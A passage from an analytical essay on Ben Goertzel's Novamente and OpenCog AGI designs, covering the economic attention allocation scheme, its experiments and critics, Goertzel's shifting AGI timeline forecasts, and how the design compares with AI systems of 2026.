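The two subgoals share a promise of 10, so if getting the ball uses 6, only 4 are left for delivering it. If each subgoal had its own promise of 10, the total requested could reach 20.

The system would choose which goals to pursue by weighing the money promised to them against the estimated effort they would take. In the Easter egg hunt, for instance, keeping count of everyone's eggs may be hard. But the system might learn that a player who beats Bill and Bob, the two fastest finders, beats everyone with probability 0.9. It would then fund the two easier goals of beating Bill and beating Bob. The program it chose to run would pay the Unit for running it and return any unspent promises to the goal.

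Choosing the best set of goals and programs under a budget is itself a hard problem. Goertzel thought simple rules would be good enough at first. If they weren't, the system would have to use more of its scarce processor time deciding how to allocate it.

### The 2009 experiments

The economic scheme was still an incomplete prototype at the time of the Easter egg paper. Goertzel listed it there as the most critical part missing if the system was to advance beyond infant-level tasks. The work on fetch, tag and hidden objects is therefore no evidence that the scheme worked.

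In 2009, Iklé, Pitt and colleagues, in *Economic Attention Networks*, described a revised version that they had implemented in OpenCog, the open-source successor to Novamente. A central bank now held the spare currency. When a MindAgent found an Atom valuable, it sent the Atom a "stimulus", which led the bank to pay it, so wages depended on some judgment of usefulness and not just on use. Rent depended on wealth:

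`rent = R × max(0, log(20s/m)/2)`

Here `R` is an adjustable base rate, `s` is the Atom's STI and `m` is the recent maximum STI of any Atom. The rent is zero until `s` exceeds a twentieth of `m`, then rises slowly as `s` increases.

Atoms also traded STI through their Hebbian links, but each could pass on only a limited share. If the limit is 40% and the lowest STI of any Atom is 0, an Atom with 10 STI and equally strong links to two others keeps 6 and sends 2 to each. Trading therefore leaves the total unchanged. If the total moved too far from a target range, the bank could adjust the rent or impose a tax.

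The experiments tested the network as an associative memory, which recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy. The network is trained on a series of patterns, in which each Atom is on or off, and then given noisy versions of them. If the cue switches on 10 Atoms in a network of 100, each of those 10 receives nine times the wage of each of the others.

Iklé and colleagues compared the economic network with a Hopfield network, a standard neural network for the same job. With the same number of nodes and links, the two had generally comparable capacity, but only when the experimenters tuned the economic network so that each memory fitted into the attentional focus. Patterns in a Hopfield experiment typically cover 20% to 50% of the network. The team expected OpenCog's memories to be ten to a hundred times smaller, or 2 to 50 Atoms in a network of 1,000. In preliminary results, turning frequently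 recurring patterns into new Atoms increased capacity further, which gives some support to Novamente's plan to do this with maps. The paper gave no capacity figures or error rates and left fuller results for a later publication.

They also offered a proof that, with suitable settings, the network settles into a stable state. But the proof treats the formula for the probability that an Atom trades as if it gave the Atom's new STI, and it leaves out the trading itself, so it doesn't show that the full system converges. They only outlined a proof for a second version of the economy, which added taxes and welfare payments to push every Atom towards breaking even.

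Even with complete numbers, a memory test would be weak evidence of whether the scheme makes a reasoning system more efficient, because a network can complete familiar patterns well and still direct inference to the wrong facts. Iklé and colleagues planned to have PLN choose its steps by STI, reward the Atoms involved according to how much each step helped, update the economy, and repeat. They listed experiments on this among their priorities.

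### Criticism and later tests

Helgason's doctoral thesis, *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Reykjavík University, 2013), reviewed the scheme as part of OpenCog's design. He considered its approach to attention somewhat unique and accepted that it had worked on small problems, but thought questions about scaling remained unanswered. This is a serious objection, because the scheme is meant for large problems. The 2006 design periodically visits every Atom to update its importance, and the 2009 equations represent trading as a table with a row and a column for every Atom. For a million Atoms, that table has a trillion entries. Most would be zero if each Atom had few links, but in the experiments, networks with fewer links remembered less.

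Later tests did not settle the question. *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues, 2014) tested PLN together with the attention economy on two standard problems from work on Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical rules. PLN handled the problems adequately, but attention added little value in the preliminary results, possibly because small test problems contain few irrelevant facts to ignore. *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues, 2016) did report a benefit from having attention guide inference while inference drew attention to surprising conclusions, but its demonstration used a very simple logical problem. A better test would keep the problem fixed, add increasing numbers of irrelevant Atoms,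 and compare the attention economy with random choice and with a simple rule such as preferring recently used Atoms.

Helgason, Thórisson and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Attention Mechanism for Embedded Intelligent Systems*, set out what such a mechanism needs. They reviewed three architectures, including Wang's NARS, but did not discuss Novamente or OpenCog. They found that all three focused on goal-directed attention and neglected alertness to unexpected events, such as hearing one's own name across a noisy room. They also wanted attention to control which processes run as well as which data they receive, and to account for the time and computing power available.

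Novamente's design handles the choice of processes fairly well, since MindAgents and learned programs have to pay in an internal currency to run. It handles alertness less well. Goertzel wanted the focus to shift quickly to new stimuli, but under his equations an Atom earns currency for being used or for helping other Atoms, and there is no term for being unexpected. A system busy with an egg hunt should notice if the couch catches fire, even if fire has never been useful to it. The equations also have no deadlines and do not raise the price of processor time when the machine is busy.

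Helgason and colleagues concluded that adding attention to an existing architecture would be highly problematic, because attention overlaps so much with the control of the whole system. This supports Goertzel's view that one should design the whole before the parts. Yet his team replaced one attention scheme with another while keeping the AtomSpace and the MindAgents, so attention may be easier to separate from the rest than Goertzel or Helgason's group thought. Neither side had the evidence to settle this in 2014, as Helgason and colleagues had not fully implemented their mechanism either.

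## How soon was human-level AI expected, and how did outside researchers judge the claims?

Goertzel often gave dates for human-level AI, some for finishing the software, some for what a well-funded team could achieve, and the most recent for when AGI will arrive. In their chapter from around 2004, Goertzel and Pennachin estimated that completing the implementation would take one to two years. They expected that teaching the system would then produce an autonomous AGI, but they did not say how long the teaching would take. In the preface to the same book, they wrote that the most optimistic serious estimates they had heard for AGI were five to ten years.

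Most of the later forecasts depended on funding. Goertzel (2007), in a talk printed early that year, said computer scientists could quite possibly build a powerful AGI by 2020 if there was a concerted effort to fund them. He admitted that the date would seem arbitrary. He said his own project might need only five years. He thought copying the workings of the human brain would take until about 2040, because nobody yet understood its higher functions.

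In its coverage of the Singularity Summit conference, The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel had given a 2006 talk entitled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now said he had seven years left. The Singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to transform the world, so this was a bolder prediction than AGI alone. In his latest forecast, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) gave 2027–28 as his best guess for a breakthrough to human-level AGI by anyone, without making it conditional on funding.

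| When | Source | Time allowed | For what | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2004 | Goertzel and Pennachin | 1–2 years | Finished Novamente software, before teaching | None stated |
| 2006 | The New Atlantis | 10 years | A positive Singularity | A real effort |
| Early 2007 | Goertzel | Until 2020 | Powerful AGI from computer science | Concerted funding |
| Early 2007 | Goertzel | 5 years | AGI from Novamente | Enough funding, and everything going right |
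| 2008 | Goertzel | 3–10 years | Human-level AGI from OpenCogPrime | Adequate funding |
| 2009 | The New Atlantis | 7 years | A positive Singularity | A real effort |
| 2010 | Goertzel | About 5 years, perhaps 3 or as many as 8 | An "AGI toddler" | About $25 million in the US, or $10–13 million elsewhere |
| January 2026 | Goertzel | Until 2027–28 | Human-level AGI from any project | None |

OpenCogPrime, later called CogPrime, was the version of the Novamente design that Goertzel planned to build in the open-source OpenCog project. The "toddler" would be a robot or virtual character with roughly the general intelligence of a small child.

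### What the missed dates prove

Every date in the table except the last has passed. But the forecast of AGI within five years depended on funding, so it can't turn out false if the funding never came. Goertzel made this defence in 2008, saying that as far as he could recall, all his projections about his own work leading to human-level AGI had assumed adequate funding, which Novamente had never had. This fairly answers anyone who treats the five-year forecast as a failed prediction. It also means that the forecast was never tested, so a possible funder had to judge it on other evidence.

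The estimate of one to two years is the best evidence of that kind. Goertzel and Pennachin attached no funding condition to it, and they justified it by the detail of the design and their prototyping since 1997. They also wrote that one part of the system, learning programs by evolution, might take up to a year to finish "at the present rate of progress". They therefore seem to have had their existing team in mind, though they hoped for a much broader initiative over the next few years.

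In the talk printed in early 2007, Goertzel put the implementation at "maybe 40 percent". The project had been spare-time work since 2001 and had only recently acquired three full-time people. So the projection for finishing the software was badly wrong, and a lack of money explains the slow progress but not why the designers expected it to be fast. Strictly speaking, Goertzel's defence still holds, because it was about projections for AGI rather than software. But the AGI forecasts depended on finishing the software first, so the mistake is a reason to trust them less.

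The team completed 40% of the work in six years, a little under 7% a year. At that rate, the other 60% would have taken nine more years. To finish in five, the team would have had to work almost twice as fast, with no time left for teaching. It seems reasonable to expect a large grant to double the speed of a team with three full-time members. But the calculation is generous, because it assumes that the remaining 60% was no harder than the first 40%.

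In 2010, Goertzel again gave an estimate of about 40% complete, this time for CogPrime, and said the figure depended on how one measured it. Such percentages are a poor measure of progress, because the design had changed between the two estimates and the work could have advanced without the figure rising. He added that 40% of a brain doesn't do 40% of what a brain does, and that, apart from the core infrastructure, the team had mostly built the parts its customers could use.

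Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) reported that Novamente LLC had more than 20 staff and listed the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the NIH Clinical Center, a US government research hospital, among its past and present clients. But its customers wanted fairly simple pattern mining and language analysis, and Goertzel said none had been willing to pay for a system that could reflect on itself. This supports his claim that the AGI work was short of money.

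In 2008 he thought funding of $10 million a year for a decade ($100 million in total) would be ample, but that a careful and fairly lucky team might achieve amazing results in three years on $1.5 million a year ($4.5 million in total). In 2010 he gave a more detailed budget for 33 people at an average cost of $130,000 a year. That comes to about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office, or $25 million over five years.

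Goertzel had previously had a team of that size. By his own count, 45 people did AGI research at Webmind between 1998 and 2001, and the system they built was too slow to teach. Webmind had slower computers, a less efficient architecture and less time than he asked for in 2010, so its failure doesn't refute the later forecasts. But in 2010 he described CogPrime as the same design he had been refining since about 1996. If so, the design had already had one well-funded trial, in which the team discovered a serious problem it had not foreseen.

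Shortening the estimate from ten years to seven is harder to defend, unless it was a joke. If the ten years were supposed to start when a real effort began, and none had begun by 2009, the estimate should still have been ten years.

Goertzel said in 2008 that he had neither a proof that OpenCogPrime would work nor a rigorous calculation behind his dates. If his estimate was off by a factor of five, he would consider the work about equally worthwhile, but a factor of ten would make him think seriously about other approaches, such as brain scanning. Ten times his shortest estimate is 30 years, so delay alone would not have made him reconsider before 2038. This is a reasonable attitude for a researcher with a long-term goal, but it makes the dates nearly useless to anyone else checking on the project.

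### Judgments of the design

The most official assessment was *Integrated Cognition* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2004), a survey for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Rolfe and Haugh compared about fifteen architectures on a chart with six axes, such as learning strategies and reasoning mechanisms, with harder abilities further from the centre. The learning axis ran from rote learning out to exploration and discovery. They called Novamente "a very general integrated model" that could supply concepts and components for larger systems.

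Rolfe and Haugh used almost exactly the same sentence for two other systems, so it doesn't single out Novamente for praise. Goertzel supplied the information for Novamente's chart, as the other designers did for theirs, and nobody tested whether the software could do what the charts showed. Rolfe and Haugh found that newer or proposed systems reached further along some of the axes than established ones. This may be partly because it is easier to claim an ability for an unfinished system. They put Novamente in the newer group and warned that the capabilities of such systems might not exist yet.

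Mark Waser, who had read the detailed design, thought Novamente was very good at discovering patterns in large amounts of data, and he firmly believed that someone could build an AGI on top of it. But he also thought that parts of the design, such as reasoning by analogy, still depended on something close to a miracle. He thought Novamente looked so promising partly because so much of it was still undecided, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was completely designed. His main complaint was that it was far more complicated than an AGI needed to be, much as a flying machine doesn't need the biology of a bird. He expected a shorter and easier approach to overtake it.

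Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, agreed with most of this but had a deeper worry. He argued that when a system gets big enough, subtle interactions between its components start to dominate its behaviour, and nobody can predict the result from the components alone. He gave inference control as one example.

In 2010, Goertzel argued that all of CogPrime's parts were very likely to work roughly as expected, and that if they did, the whole should reach human-level AGI. He accepted that several research problems remained, each about big enough for a doctoral thesis, but considered them tractable. Loosemore rejected the inference from the parts to the whole. He answered that assigning a PhD to each problem separately wouldn't be enough, because the difficulty lay in how the parts would behave together. This objection is especially awkward for Goertzel, who designed the whole first because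 the parts affect one another so much. Only a large working system could have settled the matter, and none existed.

Other sceptics thought that AGI researchers of every school, Goertzel included, lacked the essential knowledge of how brains work. Goertzel agreed that nobody had this knowledge but saw that as a reason not to wait for it. He conceded that his approach was riskier, since computer scientists might not be clever enough to find a design that worked. He has turned out to be right on the general point, because engineers have built very capable AI without first working out how the brain thinks, though they used artificial neural networks, an idea originally inspired by the brain.

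Goertzel's 2009 talk did not impress the reporter for The New Atlantis. Goertzel spent a long time on the ambiguity of natural language, which the reporter considered an elementary problem that AI researchers had failed to solve since the field began. Goertzel then pointed to programs that had made scientific findings by processing data, which the reporter called "a strangely antiquated argument". These quick reactions during a talk had little to do with the architecture, but they match the designers' admission that their results so far were closer to data mining than to AGI.

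Some of the people best placed to judge the design had ties to Goertzel. Pei Wang had worked with him on the first version of PLN. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. He described general intelligence as a system of interdependent, specialised processes, which is close to the premise behind Novamente, but one can accept that premise and still doubt that Goertzel had chosen the right processes. Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of AGI and helped to fund OpenCog in 2008. Goertzel said then that he and Yudkowsky had not worked closely together and that the institute had invited him to develop a separate line of research, so the funding is not evidence that Yudkowsky endorsed the design.

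In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, and Goertzel agreed that AGI was likely this century and could threaten humanity's existence, but they disagreed about how to reason. Goertzel argued that the mathematical case for probability theory, including Cox's, does not apply to minds with limited computing power. Muehlhauser replied that such minds can still approximate the ideal. Four years earlier, Goertzel and his co-authors had used Cox's theorem to defend PLN against Wang. Now Goertzel was making an objection very like Wang's, and Muehlhauser's reply was much like the old defence of PLN. PLN might still be a good tool, and Goertzel said he liked probabilistic reasoning without considering it uniquely powerful. But he could no longer rely on Cox to argue that an AGI should reason with probabilities.

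All these judgments came from reading about the design, discussing it or hearing Goertzel describe it. None of the critics reported running the software on a task they chose themselves. Helgason's review of the attention economy was independent and technical, but it covered only one component. Outsiders therefore had good reasons to doubt the forecasts, but very little evidence about how well the whole system would have worked.

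### OpenCog, CogPrime and Hyperon

In 2008, Novamente LLC released source code from the Novamente Cognition Engine, which became the starting point for OpenCog. Volunteers and students could now work on it, and Goertzel thought they might conceivably reach AGI without funding, though he considered this a particularly difficult path. He finished the last chapter of a two-volume book about the design in 2010 and expected to publish it the next year, but it came out in 2014. The second volume, *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014), describes CogPrime in 562 pages.

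The book made it much easier for outsiders to examine the design in detail, about ten years after the designers had called Novamente completely designed. Goertzel described the manuscript as a careful qualitative argument for the whole design, with detailed formal treatments of some parts, and did not claim that it would prove his case. Its last chapter explained how the system would respond if someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. He most wanted a demonstration impressive enough to do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight, but he needed such a demonstration to get the funding to build it.

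OpenCog later received support from the Hong Kong government and the robot maker Hanson Robotics, among others. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) described Hyperon as a "mostly from-the-ground-up rewrite" of OpenCog, based on similar principles but with a variety of new ideas. Goertzel's teams had done much the same when they replaced Webmind with Novamente. Both times they kept the theory and rebuilt the software, which suggests that they blamed the engineering for the slow progress. They may have been right, but keeping the theory through every rewrite also meant that it was never fully tested.

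Goertzel said that by late 2025 Hyperon had extremely fast and scalable versions of the AtomSpace and of its programming language, MeTTa, but that there was still work to be done. The ASI Alliance, a group of decentralised AI projects that he heads, published his statement. These gains in speed and scalability are improvements in infrastructure, like the thousandfold speed-up from Webmind to Novamente, and are little evidence of how well the system can think. Hyperon also uses deep neural networks alongside logic and evolutionary learning, which is a considerable change from 2004.

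### The design beside the AI of 2026

In their chapter, Goertzel and Pennachin thought neural networks and reinforcement learning were poor ways to learn procedures. They wrote that reinforcement learning had "rarely been successfully applied in practice", and they gave it only a supporting role to evolution. By contrast, developers of the leading systems of 2026 train very large neural networks to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at solving problems, writing programs and carrying out long tasks.

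The two judgments were reasonable in 2004. Computers were much slower, and the designers used "reinforcement learning" mainly to mean older methods, such as John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules compete and gain strength when they lead to rewards. They were wrong to treat the weaknesses of these methods as a lasting reason to build a different kind of system. The networks in today's leading systems learned most of their abilities without an AtomSpace, a separate logic or an internal currency. These systems also use separate tools, such as web search and programs that run code, but the tools mostly return finished results to the network, which Goertzel would have called loose integration.

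Goertzel and Pennachin complained that no existing program could correctly parse 90% of the sentences in a random e-mail from the internet. They blamed the separation of grammar from meaning and expected Novamente to make a breakthrough by combining the two. They were right about the problem, but the breakthrough came from neural networks that learned grammar and meaning together from huge amounts of text. The chapter includes an imaginary conversation in which a user asks a future Novamente about Chinese speakers in African countries who send their children to school in South America. Novamente asks for the question to be rephrased, and the user has to write it as a formal query with seven conditions, whereas an ordinary chatbot can now interpret the original sentence.

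Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, saying so after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Neither gave a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's abilities with tests that researchers had proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Goertzel chairs the society, according to its announcement of *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, so it isn't a neutral judge of his forecasts.

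The test is nevertheless close to Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of general intelligence. In January 2026, Goertzel wrote that AGI was possible that year but not probable, and that scaling existing language models further probably wouldn't produce it. He named Hyperon as one alternative. If Astra counts as AGI, his predicted date was only a year or two too late, but he had underestimated the approach that produced it. Otherwise, his forecast remains open until the end of 2028.
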